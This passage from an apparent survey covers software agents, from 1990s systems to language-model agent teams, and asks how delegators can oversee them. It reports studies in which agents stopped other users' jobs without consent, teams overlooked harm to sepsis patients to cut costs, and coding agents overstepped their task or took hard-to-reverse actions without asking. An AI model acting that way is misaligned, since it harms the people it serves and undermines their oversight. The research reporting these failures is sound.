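p × Q_user + (1 − p) × Q_agent − W,

where p is the chance that she answers in time, Q_user and Q_agent are the average values of her decision and the agent's, and W is the average cost to everyone of waiting. The full version takes account of when she might answer. Scerri and colleagues calculated these values for a small meeting in which the user has an active part:

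| User's location | Agent decides at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then agent decides | Ask, postpone, then agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Outside the department | 14.8 | −60,000,000 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| The meeting room | 14.8 | −200,000 | 39.2 | 39.1 |

The units are arbitrary and the designers chose the penalties, so the size of the negative numbers means little. But the calculation explains why the first version had trouble. Waiting indefinitely scores very badly wherever the user is, and the best sequence depends on the user's location, but the first version had only one sequence.

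The new Friday chose among sequences using a Markov decision process, a method for finding the best action in every situation when outcomes are uncertain. The model of each meeting had 2,800 states. It penalized every postponement and effectively ruled out a fourth. Under one of the resulting policies, Friday asked the user what to do if she hadn't arrived five minutes before the meeting. It kept waiting at the scheduled start and, if she was still missing five minutes later, postponed the meeting by 15 minutes.

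Users could also forbid or require particular actions. Some forbade Friday to move meetings into the lunch hour. A user who knew she would always answer in her office could require Friday to ask her whenever she was there at the time of a meeting. Most people could not describe their habits as probabilities and utilities, but they could write rules like these, and the program then found the best policy that obeyed them.

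Over the seven months, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of the delays on their own. They chose the presenter without human help in five of seven auctions. After the redesign they never repeated the four serious errors, and a typical mistake was to ask a user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

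The group exchanged very few emails about late meetings while the agents were running. But there was no comparison group, and the users included the designers, who had good reason to be patient. Some users came to meetings a minute or two early in case their Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Others disliked having their location on a web page, or worried about the card numbers the system used to buy lunch. A retrospective, *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (2008), says that the project was meant to study coordination among agents but raised unexpected questions about autonomy, privacy and social norms.

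### Teams of language-model agents

Language-model agents can negotiate in English, so they no longer need a specially designed language. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of such agents behaves as safely as a single agent with the same model. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models. Each team had a project manager, which divided the work, and eight programmers. In the basic version, the programmers could not message one another.

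In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of those patients, which would bring the average cost to $1,445 even if nobody else was treated. The agents could not meet both targets, so they had to choose between them.

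The teams favoured saving money more strongly. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. If V in Nwana's formula is the share of cases caught, these teams of nine did worse than one member working alone. But on the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, against 12 to 17 for the others. Someone who has tested a model alone, or in a team on another task, therefore can't predict from those results how a team will do on a new task.

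Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had a language model read the agents' transcripts and found that teams tested the complete program less often than single agents, noticed harm to patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they did notice. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Controlling for these three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points. This is a statistical association, and on the news task it held consistently for only one model.

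Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that it was responsible for safety. On the sepsis task, a group chat helped only some models. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, worked better and raised the average by 26 points. The gain rose to 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety document before dividing the work. The document alone added 15 points, apparently by making the agents more cautious, since they didn't test more often.

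All the agents in those teams worked for the same user. In 77 scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that each serve a different user and have to share something. They compared these agents with a single coordinating agent that received all the users' requests. The table gives results for Opus 5, with Sonnet 5 in brackets.

| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | One agent per user, with messages |
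|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% (32%) | 30% (12%) |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% (93%) | 81% (78%) |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% (74%) | 71% (65%) |

As the teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Some models from other companies instead stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, although they were probably worse for the users whose jobs were affected.

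Communication didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents scored 70% when they could message one another and 81% when they couldn't and relied on shared patient notes instead. Their main mistake was offering urgent patients a later appointment instead of moving a routine one. Clearer instructions about this, and about finishing a booking before ending the call, raised the messaging team's score to 95%, above the coordinator's. The remedy for the computing budget was a lead agent that set priorities for the others. With up to eight users, a lead agent told to rank jobs by value also beat the coordinator.

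A company that runs a whole team of agents can appoint a lead or a safety officer for it. A patient whose agent shares a clinic's calendar with fifty other agents has no authority over the others, so the clinic would have to write the instructions that all of them follow.

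## Reactive agents: behaviour without a plan to inspect

A clinic can write instructions for patients' agents that read English, but a reactive agent can't read instructions. Unlike a deliberative agent, it also has no plan for a user to read. It has only its next action, and its designer decided in advance how it would choose that action.

"Reactive" here describes how an agent is designed, whereas Franklin and Graesser use the word to mean that an agent responds in a timely way. A program that checks a disk once a night and follows fixed rules has a reactive design, although it may respond hours late. A buyer can measure response time, but she needs to know how the program works to find out whether it has a plan she could read.

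### Brooks's layers

Most robot builders of the early 1980s divided a control system into stages, such as sensing, modelling the world, planning and moving. A robot needed every stage before it could do anything. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), Rodney Brooks of MIT divided the system by behaviour instead. At level 0 the robot avoids touching things, at level 1 it also wanders, and at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable. Brooks's higher levels included making maps and plans, but he later argued that a robot needs no symbolic model, because the world is its own best model.

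Brooks built level 0 first, debugged it thoroughly and never altered it again. Level 1 was a separate layer that could read and sometimes replace data in level 0. He called this a subsumption architecture, because the higher layers can take over the roles of the lower ones.

Each layer consists of small modules that move between a few named states by fixed rules. The "avoid" module has two inputs, a heading and a force. The force represents a push away from every point the sonar detects. Each push weakens with the square of the distance, so a wall two metres away pushes a quarter as hard as one a metre away. The module combines the force with the heading, sends a command to move if the result exceeds a threshold, then goes back to waiting. In one of its four states, named "plan", the module only chooses a direction for that moment.

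A higher layer can override a lower one by suppression, which replaces a module's input, or by inhibition, which blocks its output. Both expire quickly. On a walking robot that Brooks described later, they lasted two clock ticks, about 0.08 seconds, unless the higher layer sent another message. If the higher layer crashes, the lower one therefore regains control almost at once.

This is the main reason to think such robots are robust. A robot whose exploring layer has failed will still wander around without hitting anyone. But its owner may be slow to notice the failure, because the robot still moves sensibly.

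### Sumpy's four layers

Sumpy, the file-maintenance program, applies the same design to software. Its layers are called Wanderer, Compressor, Back-Up and Sleepy. Each examines the file system with Unix commands such as "ls", which lists a directory's files, and acts through others such as "cd", which changes directory. The layers hardly communicate, but a higher one can suppress those below it.

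Suppose Wanderer enters a directory containing a large report that nobody has opened for two months. This triggers Compressor, which stops Wanderer from moving on until the file is compressed. Back-Up then copies the file to another disk. When someone starts a long calculation, Sleepy suspends the other three layers, and once the computer is quiet again, Wanderer moves to the next directory. The triggers in this example are invented. None of the layers has a list of directories to visit or a target for free space.

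According to *Control Structures for Software Agents*, a dissertation that describes Sumpy, a developer can add a new maintenance task without changing the existing layers. This helps the developer more than the user. Weld and Etzioni imagined asking the Softbot to bring disk use below 90%, but Sumpy, as described, has no way to accept such a goal. A user who needs more space by Friday would have to adjust a trigger, if the designer had provided a setting for it, or have someone write another layer.

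Layers that work individually may still fail when combined. On a computer that was busy day and night, the Sleepy layer could keep Sumpy asleep while the disk filled up. Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each would be doing what its designer intended.

### Pengi and the work its designers did

The program Pengi plays a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. *Situated Activity*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates the approach with two rules: run away when something is chasing you, and kick through any wall you run into. The penguin runs and kicks again and again because the game keeps putting it in those situations. The rules contain no loop to repeat these steps, though a conventional programmer might write one. Agre and Chapman (1987), in *Pengi*, call the result "apparently planful activity", and someone watching could easily credit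 the program with a plan it doesn't have.

Programs in this style identify things by their role in what the agent is doing. They use descriptions such as "the block I'm pushing" instead of recording that block 213 is at a certain position. This saves a great deal of work, but it would make it hard for a user to add an exception such as "leave block 213 where it is".

Nwana repeats Pattie Maes's observation that planning leaves much to the agent, while Pengi's approach leaves much to the designers. David Chapman largely agreed, writing in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that most of the work of designing such a system was finding and using the regularities of the game.

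Chapman was replying to Matthew Ginsberg, who had argued that an agent could not store a response to every situation. An agent with n yes-or-no sensors has 2ⁿ possible readings, so 50 sensors would give more than a thousand trillion. Chapman answered that most of the differences between situations don't matter. To demonstrate this, he spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of labelled blocks. In his example, 45 blocks can form 45!, or about 10⁵⁶, arrangements, yet a circuit of 152 logic gates selects every action.

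Blockhead does this by keeping track of only a few places in the scene. It puts one marker on the block it has to copy and another on a block with the same label. It moves anything on top of the second block to the table, adds that block to the new stack, moves the first marker up one block, and repeats these steps until it reaches the top.

A user can give Blockhead a new word to spell by building a different stack for it to copy. So a reactive agent can sometimes get a new goal from its surroundings, as a thermostat does from its dial, but only a kind of goal that its designer provided for. Blockhead is efficient because it doesn't record what it moves out of the way. For the same reason, to reach a block marked E it would dismantle a tower that someone else needed. Weld and Etzioni's constraints could forbid this only if Blockhead had a plan to check.

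Chapman conceded that Pengi was limited to one game, did not improve with practice, and could not recognise some kinds of new situation. He also denied that it was reactive. Its visual system stores the positions of its markers, so Pengi may respond differently to the same input. Pengi still meets Nwana's definition, which excludes symbolic models and plans but not a small memory. In Russell and Norvig's scheme, however, this memory makes it more like a model-based reflex agent than a simple reflex agent.

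### Agents that relieved a telephone network

Pengi is a single agent in a game. When many simple agents share an environment, the whole system may behave in ways that nobody programmed into any of them. Researchers call this emergent behaviour. Two researchers at BT tried to use it to control congestion in a telephone network.

A telephone call usually passes through several exchanges. Each exchange has a routing table that lists, for every destination, the neighbouring exchange to try next. If an exchange on the route is full, the call fails. In *Mobile Software Agents for Control in Telecommunications Networks* (1994), Appleby and Steward proposed sending agents from exchange to exchange to rewrite the tables. A "load agent" looks for the best routes to the exchange where it started, preferring those whose fullest exchange has the most spare capacity. "Parent agents" travel the network,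 record where traffic and congestion are heavy, and launch load agents where they seem to be needed. The agents don't send one another messages.

*Mobile software agents for control of distributed systems* (Steward and Appleby, 1994) compares this arrangement to an insect colony and argues that it could make a control system simple, adaptable and robust. In the paper's simulation, fixed routes led to severe local congestion, which the agents prevented by spreading the traffic. The work won an award from the British Computer Society. But *Ant-like agents for load balancing in telecommunications networks* (Schoonderwoerd, Holland and Bruten) says that the traffic was rather limited and that the published account contained only one quantitative example.

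Schoonderwoerd and colleagues repeated the work on a simulated network of 30 exchanges, laid out like one of BT's, and found two faults. Load agents with different information could change parts of the same route, so that a call went round in a circle until it had filled an exchange. The agents also chose long detours through quiet exchanges. These detours take up room in more exchanges, which can cause new congestion and lead the agents to choose even longer detours. Emergent behaviour can include faults that an engineer would miss by studying one agent at a time. To address these faults, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues allowed only one load agent per starting exchange, changed which routes it updated, and made it favour shorter ones.

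They also designed simpler agents, modelled on ants that leave scent trails. Each ant travels to a random destination and chooses its next exchange by chance, using probabilities in the table where it is. When it arrives from a neighbouring exchange, it makes later ants bound for its own starting point more likely to go through that neighbour. If the old probability is p, the new one is

(p + Δp) / (1 + Δp), where Δp = 0.08 / age + 0.005.

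Age is the number of time steps since the ant set out. The table's other probabilities for that destination are divided by 1 + Δp, which keeps the total at 1. If p is 0.5, an ant of age 2 raises it to about 0.522, but an ant of age 10 raises it only to about 0.506, so short routes gain more. A congested exchange also delays ants, by as many as 80 steps if it is full, so they are older when they leave and change the probabilities less. Telephone calls go to the neighbour with the highest probability.

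Each result below is an average over ten simulated traffic patterns. For the last two columns, the experimenters stopped launching agents halfway through and left the routing tables as they were.

| Calls that failed | Same traffic pattern throughout | New pattern halfway | Same pattern, agents stopped | New pattern, agents stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shortest routes | 12.6% | 12.5% | – | – |
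| Appleby and Steward's agents | 9.2% | 9.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Improved version of those agents | 4.2% | 4.4% | 6.4% | 8.0% |
| Ants | 1.8% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

The ants did best, although no ant ever compares two routes. The last two columns also show that an operator can stop the agents without stopping the network. How much performance then suffers depends on how much the traffic changes afterwards. The network keeps the routes the agents last made, so if those include a loop, the operator also has to repair the routing table.

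The tables show an operator where calls are going now, but not where the ants will send them in an hour. All these results come from simulations. Tech Monitor's *British Telecom obeys the injunction to go to the ant* reports that Steward expected such software to be in practical use within two to three years. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues still had to test whether their ants could cope with broken links, a growing network, or the failure of some of the ants.

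Nwana discusses Appleby and Steward's system under mobile agents, and its agents move. Appleby and Steward also drew on Brooks's architecture, which would make their agents reactive. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues object that these agents use precise algorithms, elaborate records and complex rules of thumb. A parent agent's record of traffic is arguably a model of the network, so "reactive" suits the ants better. The ants also move, and Nwana's scheme allows an agent to be both mobile and reactive.

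For a telephone company, the label "reactive" is more informative than "mobile". The main danger for a mobile agent's user is a dishonest host, but the company owns all the exchanges its agents run on. It has more reason to worry about what hundreds of agents will do together.

### Relying on an agent that has accepted nothing

In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, a company that lets software ants route its calls has delegated only weakly, because the ants have not agreed to anything. A traveller can check her agent's booking against her request, but the company has given the ants no request, so it has to decide what counts as success, such as fewer than 3% of calls failing, and find evidence that the ants will achieve it.

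Someone who delegates to reactive agents can test them, preferably in conditions like those where they will work. Brooks refused to build a special environment for his robots and ran them in laboratories and computer rooms. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues changed the call traffic halfway through a run, and their simulated ants lost more calls at first, then recovered as they adapted. That is good evidence of how the ants handle changes in traffic, but not of how they would handle a severed cable.

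Once the ants are running, the company should watch the whole network, since it can learn almost nothing from the movements of a single ant. The share of failed calls is easy to measure, but it rises only after customers have lost calls, and the company can't tell from it which rule caused the trouble.

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling offered a way to get some assurance about a reactive agent through proof. In their theory of situated automata, a machine's state carries the information that something is true if it is true whenever the machine is in that state. If a wire in a robot's circuit is on only when the path ahead is clear, the wire being on carries the information that the path is clear, even though the circuit contains no explicit statement of it. The designer describes the agent in a formal logic, and a compiler turns the description into a digital circuit. She can then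 try to prove, for example, that the robot moves forward only when its path is clear.

Any such proof depends on assumptions about the sensors and the surroundings. If the robot's sensors can't detect glass, the proof won't hold in a building with glass doors. The buyer still has no plan to read, but she can compare the assumptions with her building.

### Robust parts and unpredictable wholes

Supporters of reactive agents argued that they were simple, fast and hard to break. Deliberative agents could be slow and could fail when the world no longer matched their models. Reactive agents have no model to keep up to date, and a group of them can probably lose a member without disaster.

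Nwana asked how anyone would enlarge or debug such a system, and what would happen if its environment changed. Brooks had tried to answer these questions, but Nwana did not find the answers very convincing. He also complained that getting the intended behaviour to emerge "smacks of 'trial and error'". Schoonderwoerd and colleagues did arrive at their formula for delaying ants "after some trial and error".

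Two years later, Müller knew of no robot with Brooks's architecture that could cooperate or do complex tasks that required working out how to reach a goal. Maes had tried to add goals by linking modules that activate and inhibit one another. Müller thought this useful but found the resulting behaviour hard to understand, predict and verify.

The argument that reactive agents are robust is stronger for failed parts than for changed tasks. If the exploring layer of Brooks's robot crashes, the layers below it still work. But if the robot's owner wants it to deliver mail instead, someone has to design new behaviour and test how it interacts with the old. Reactive agents are also simple, but only in their individual rules, and the user has to deal with the behaviour those rules produce together.

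### Putting a plan back on top

InteRRaP, the layered architecture for forklift robots, combines reactive rules with planning. Only its bottom layer receives data from the sensors and acts on the world. If two forklifts meet in a narrow aisle, the bottom layer stops each robot. If it has no rule for getting past, it sends a request to the layer above, which looks for another route. If there isn't one, the top layer negotiates with the other robot, and they might agree that one will back into a side aisle while the other passes.

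The joint plan, including commands that keep the two robots synchronised, then goes down through the layers, and the middle layer turns it into calls to ready-made behaviours such as driving forward. A supervisor could read the plan before either robot moved and reject it if the side aisle was closed for repairs. She can't approve the earlier emergency stop, and wouldn't want to, because the robot has to brake before anyone could answer.

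The bottom layer therefore stays fast and unsupervised, and it also controls when the planners start work. If it misclassifies a pallet jutting into the aisle as open floor, it doesn't request a new plan, so the robot keeps driving and the supervisor has no new plan to read. She has to rely on earlier tests of this layer, as she would with a purely reactive robot.

A plan is a less reliable guide in TouringMachines, another hybrid architecture, because all three layers receive sensor data and can issue commands at the same time. Rules block some of these inputs and commands to prevent conflicts. Müller points out that complex applications need many such rules, which are very hard to make consistent. A supervisor who had read the planning layer's plan would also need to know when the rules might let another layer act against it.

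Chapman rejected combinations of planners and reactive systems because he thought planning took too much computation and reactive systems were too short-sighted for the two to be useful even together. His objection is about performance, and a supervisor might accept a slower robot if she could read its plans. The objection is stronger in an aisle full of people, where a plan may be out of date before she has finished reading it.

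Müller describes a 1992 design by Lyons and Hendriks in which the planner supervises the reactive part. The reactive part runs continuously, without waiting for the planner. The planner checks whether the reactive part's behaviour fits the current goals, and adds or removes rules if it doesn't. A user can therefore change the goals without redesigning the agent, but a bad rule may act several times before the planner removes it.

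## Does an agent's type settle how much oversight it needs?

A supervisor who knows that a forklift robot has a planning layer also knows that she may get to read a plan before it passes another robot, though not before it brakes. Other types of agent give their users other things to read and other chances to step in. It is tempting to conclude that anyone who finds out an agent's type will know how to oversee it. The argument for this has three premises:

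1. Each type of agent hides something different from the person who delegates to it.
2. What she can't see, and when she can still intervene, determine the controls she needs.
3. She can find out the agent's type before she sets it to work.

Nwana did not draw this conclusion from his list, but the list would be far more useful to a delegator if it were true.

Suppose a traveller has a job interview in Boston at two o'clock and wants a flight for no more than $300. The table shows a version of this task for each type of agent.

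| Agent and its part in the trip | What she is least sure of | Limits beforehand | Monitoring | Checking | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface: learns from her past bookings and fills in the airline's form | What she wants, since she may have taken early flights only because they were cheap | A high "do-it" threshold for purchases | Its entries appear on her screen | Read the form before paying | Close the form |
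| Information: searches airlines and reports the best fare | Which fares it missed, and what it did on the sites | A list of sources, and a ban on forms that do more than search | A log of the sites it visits | Search one or two airlines herself | End the program, though it can't recall what it has sent |
| Mobile: goes to the airlines' computers and buys there | What the hosts do to it | A card with a $300 limit, and a deadline | Hosts' reports, which may be false | Compare her bank statement with the airline's confirmation | Ask the host, and block the card |
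| Collaborative: gets a flight and a hotel through other agents | What it told them and what they did | Which agents it may use, a shared budget, and an arrival time | Messages between the agents | Confirmations from the airline and the hotel | Stop it and every agent it engaged |
| Reactive: buys when a morning fare falls below $300 | How its rule behaves in cases nobody tested | A maximum of one ticket, and a trial on old fares | Tickets bought and money spent | Whether the flight gets her there on time | Switch it off, though she keeps any tickets |

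The table appears to support the argument. The interface agent and the mobile agent may buy the same seat at the same price, but the person delegating can close the interface agent's form on her own screen, while she can only ask an airline to stop the mobile agent's program on its computer. The reactive agent needs a limit that appears in no other row, because its rule is to buy when the fare is low, and it may buy a second ticket the next morning if the fare stays low.

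Other controls apply to more types of agent than the table shows. A card with a $300 limit would help with any agent that can pay, and she should read the airline's confirmation whichever agent booked the flight. The table lists each control where it seems to matter most, based on a guess about what is likely to go wrong.

### Agents that belong in several rows

Nwana gave a reason to doubt that each type hides something of its own. He wrote that information agents face mostly the same challenges and criticisms as interface agents if they stay on one machine, and as mobile agents if they move. If he was right, the traveller could delete the second row, check whether her agent moves, and look under interface or mobile agents instead.

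An agent's type only partly settles how much oversight it needs. A traveler who delegates a fare search can't see the fares that the agent missed, while Maes's calendar agent has no such problem because it doesn't search for anything. But most real agents fit several types. A program that learns which flights a traveler likes and then looks for them is both an interface agent and an information agent, so the traveler can be unsure about both the preferences it recorded and the fares it missed.

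Someone defending the argument could allow an agent to have more than one type and treat the table as a checklist, with the traveller following every row that fits. This works when the rows are compatible, but sometimes they conflict. An interface agent serves her better the more it knows about her, including how much extra she would pay to arrive early. A mobile agent is safer if it carries little information, because an airline that can read her limit may charge her that much. If one program is both types, she has to decide how much to tell it based on how far she trusts the airline.

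### The same type with more at stake

Nwana discusses both Pleiades, which arranged a visitor's meetings with professors, and OASIS, an air-traffic management system, as collaborative agents. The developers of OASIS tested a prototype at Sydney airport in 1995, with more than 100 agents for aircraft and more than ten others for matters such as wind and trajectories. Nobody would oversee the two systems in the same way, since a mistake by Pleiades might only leave a professor waiting in his office. Nwana listed the evaluation of collaborative agents as an unsolved problem, and asked how anyone could otherwise trust such agents to run nuclear installations and chemical plants.

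One could reply that the type tells a delegator which controls to use, and the stakes tell her how much effort to put into them. Some invented numbers show how far this goes. Suppose that any agent has a 5% chance of making a wrong booking. The traveller would overlook 20% of an interface agent's mistakes, because she sees its form, and 80% of a mobile agent's. An extra check takes time worth $20 to her and catches three quarters of the mistakes she would otherwise overlook. If m is the chance that she overlooks a mistake and L is what an overlooked mistake costs her, the check saves her an average of

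0.75 × 0.05 × m × L.

| Cost of an overlooked mistake | Check saves, interface agent | Check saves, mobile agent |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $2.25 | $9 |
| $1,500 | $11.25 | $45 |
| $9,000 | $67.50 | $270 |

Whichever agent she uses, the check is worth $20 for a $9,000 family holiday but not for a $300 ticket. The agent's type changes the decision only when a mistake would cost between about $667 and $2,667. In that range, she should check the mobile agent's work but not the interface agent's.

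The reply also assumes that higher stakes only call for more of the same controls, but some features of a task change which controls are any use. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind list eleven features, including how critical a task is, how easily someone can verify the result, whether she can reverse its effects, and how far success is a matter of taste. Booking a trip involves several tasks that differ in these ways:

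- Searching for fares changes almost nothing, but the traveller can't easily verify that the search was complete. She can repeat part of it.
- Paying for a non-refundable ticket is easy to verify and impossible to reverse. She has to approve it beforehand, because a check afterwards would find the mistake without getting her money back.
- Choosing a hotel she will like is a matter of taste, so she needs to see some options and respond to them.
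- Asking an airline about a late arrival may reveal that she has an interview. She has to decide beforehand what the agent may disclose.

An agent's type doesn't settle how much oversight it needs, because one agent could do tasks that need different amounts without changing type. Tomašev and colleagues borrow from management research the idea that no single organisational structure is best everywhere, and conclude that oversight should vary with the task. Fixed checkpoints may be enough in a stable setting. When much is uncertain, they suggest that the agent call in a person as needed. They add that monitoring a high-stakes task may cost so much that giving it to a human would be cheaper.

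An agent's type also doesn't determine when its user can intervene. According to the table, she can watch an interface agent on her screen. But the mail agent that Baum and colleagues imagine handles its user's own correspondence too quickly for her to approve each item. They start from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automation, in which a supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, because the supervisor's attention drifts. Some harm also comes only from many actions combined, each of which would have looked acceptable on the screen. A fast interface agent can therefore be as hard to supervise as a program on someone else's computer, although it is much easier to switch off.

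### Agents that change after deployment

A user may know an agent's type when she starts using it and still not know what it will do a year later. Nwana reports that the Calendar Apprentice learned several thousand rules about its users' scheduling preferences over five user-years. Users could edit the rules, but few people would read thousands of them. The Calendar Apprentice was an interface agent throughout, so users could not have predicted any particular rule from its type. Nwana also asked whether learning might make a group of collaborative agents unstable.

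The argument can still hold if the user knows from the start that the agent will learn, because she can then plan to check it again. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose that whoever deploys an agent should write down which tests to repeat after a change, what results are acceptable, and how to restore the previous version. After a model upgrade, they would test whether the agent is still accurate, stays within its authority, and hands over to a person when it should. A traveller could similarly test her agent after each update by having it book an imaginary trip and checking whether it tries to pay without asking her.

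Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, suggest a certificate for the same purpose. An outside body would test an agent and state the most autonomy it may have with a given model, set of tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate. For example, an agent that gains the ability to alter a database may need approval in situations that did not arise before.

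The type of an agent built on a language model can change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the same underlying model may have a very different profile depending on its tools and where it operates. If the traveller connects her fare-searching agent to her email and credit card, the same program changes from an information agent into one that can buy tickets and write to strangers. If it engages another company's agent halfway through the task, it becomes collaborative while she is doing something else. She can be sure of its type beforehand only if someone has fixed its tools and permissions, and then she learns more from the list of permissions than from the name of the type.

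### Classifying something other than the agent

Engineers have long classified automation by how much of the work it leaves to a person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled work under the sea. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They distinguished acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

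The traveller could automate the first three and keep the last for herself, so that her agent collects fares, compares them and picks one, and she pays. Nwana's list doesn't capture this difference, because an information agent that recommends a flight and one that also buys it may have the same label. But the model is mainly a guide for designers, and a person who has already bought an agent may be unable to set the levels. Parasuraman and colleagues also judged a design first by its effects on the people who use it, such as their workload, their awareness of what is going on, their complacency and their loss of skill, and second by the risks of a wrong action.

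Feng and colleagues classify the user's role. They describe one agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and a fixed environment, and give it the same request each time, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the user's part changes:

- As an operator, she plans the work and looks for reports. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a page when she asks.
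- As a collaborator, she edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks, and can take over the others at any time.
- As a consultant, she gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. She can pause it but may be unable to take over.
- As an approver, she hears from it only when it can't go on without her or wants her to confirm something, such as a login or the format of the report.
- As an observer, she can read a log and use an emergency off-switch.

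The most direct challenge to the idea that type settles oversight is that the same agent can require constant attention from its user or almost none. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent can do.

The designer has less freedom than the example suggests, because in the example the user and the agent share a computer. If the agent were running on an airline's machine, the traveller could not take over its work and would depend on the airline even to switch it off. A reactive agent has no plan for a collaborator to edit. An agent's type therefore rules out some roles for the user but does not determine which of the remaining roles to choose.

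A person's assigned role may also differ from their role in practice. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop reading what they approve. When Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into the approval requests of paid testers, most of them approved it, acting more like observers than approvers.

An agent's level of autonomy is also hard to measure. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent with no help at first, then adding help until it completes enough of its tasks. An agent that often fails and never asks for help might need a lot of help to pass, and so be given a reassuringly low level of autonomy.

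How much oversight an agent needs depends on the range of things its tools let it do as well as on its autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five roles and holds that more autonomy calls for more rigorous controls. But a program that watches fares all night and can only read them is fairly harmless even if its user only observes, while a program that asks before each purchase can still waste a distracted approver's money. Feng and colleagues allow for this by treating autonomy and tools separately. An agent that can only use a calculator may run unsupervised for as long as its user likes.

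Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also treat an agent's power as a separate dimension, which they call efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment). Their other three dimensions are autonomy, goal complexity and generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts how they grade autonomy, which is by the tasks an agent performs, with how Feng and colleagues grade it, which is by the user's role. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade efficacy by combining the size of an agent's impact with the kind of environment. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. One with a small impact scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if people have to carry out its suggestions, and 3 if it acts directly on physical things.

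A fare adviser would score 2. An agent that buys the ticket is harder to place, because it completes the sale without a human but doesn't touch any physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel clearly think such agents matter, since one of their examples contrasts a program that recommends trades with one that makes trades worth millions of dollars. They present the scores as a rough guide that may need other dimensions, such as speed and reversibility.

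They count a goal as more complex if the agent has to meet conditions along the way. Each limit the traveller sets, such as arriving by noon or avoiding Chicago, therefore makes the agent's task harder as well as safer.

Arora and colleagues classify each action as one an agent may take on its own, one it may only propose for a person to approve, or one it may never take, whatever its instructions. This scheme is the easiest for a delegator to use. In their main example, a group of agents prepares hospital patients for discharge. The group may read a patient's chart, compare lists of medicines, and draft instructions that a clinician must approve, but it may never sign the discharge order. It also has to give up control if data missing from the chart stays missing for two hours. The traveller could let her agent search freely, have it propose a flight, and forbid it to buy anything non-refundable.

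Before anyone writes such a policy, Arora and colleagues say the team should show that it needs an agent. Their six criteria include that the steps can't be laid out in advance and that an agent would beat a simpler method by a stated margin. For the hospital, that margin is a fall of at least 20% in delays and medication errors over 90 patients. The hospital system meets all six criteria, but a proposed agent for reviewing code fails four, so they recommend a language model with a prompt instead.

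They developed the scheme with advice from two experienced practitioners and have yet to test it on a working system. Like any list of permissions, the scheme also depends on someone thinking of the actions first. Knowing an agent's type can help with this. A traveller who learns that her agent is collaborative has a reason to ask what it may tell other agents, which she might not have considered while listing what it may buy.

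### A coding agent in the terms of the 1990s

An agent might search the web for documentation, edit a programmer's files and start sub-agents to do parts of the work. Under Nwana's scheme, such an agent is an information agent while it searches and a collaborative agent once it has sub-agents. It resembles an interface agent because it works on the programmer's own files, although it may learn little about her. It writes plans, so it is closer to a deliberative agent than to a reactive one, and it isn't mobile.

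No single type describes an agent, but several of the distinctions used to define the types still help tell its risks apart. Mittal and colleagues found 6,623 descriptions of failures in Reddit posts about agents, and the percentages below are shares of that total.

Etzioni and Weld divided the Softbot's commands into those that look things up and those that change things. If the coding agent misreads some documentation, the programmer may only have to read it herself, but an unwanted edit can break her program. In 7.5% of the reports, the agent went beyond the task it had been given. In another 4.2%, it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking.

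An agent that starts sub-agents can start too many or give them too much access. These problems account for only 0.6% of the reports, but Mittal and colleagues place them among the failures that people considered both severe and hard to notice.

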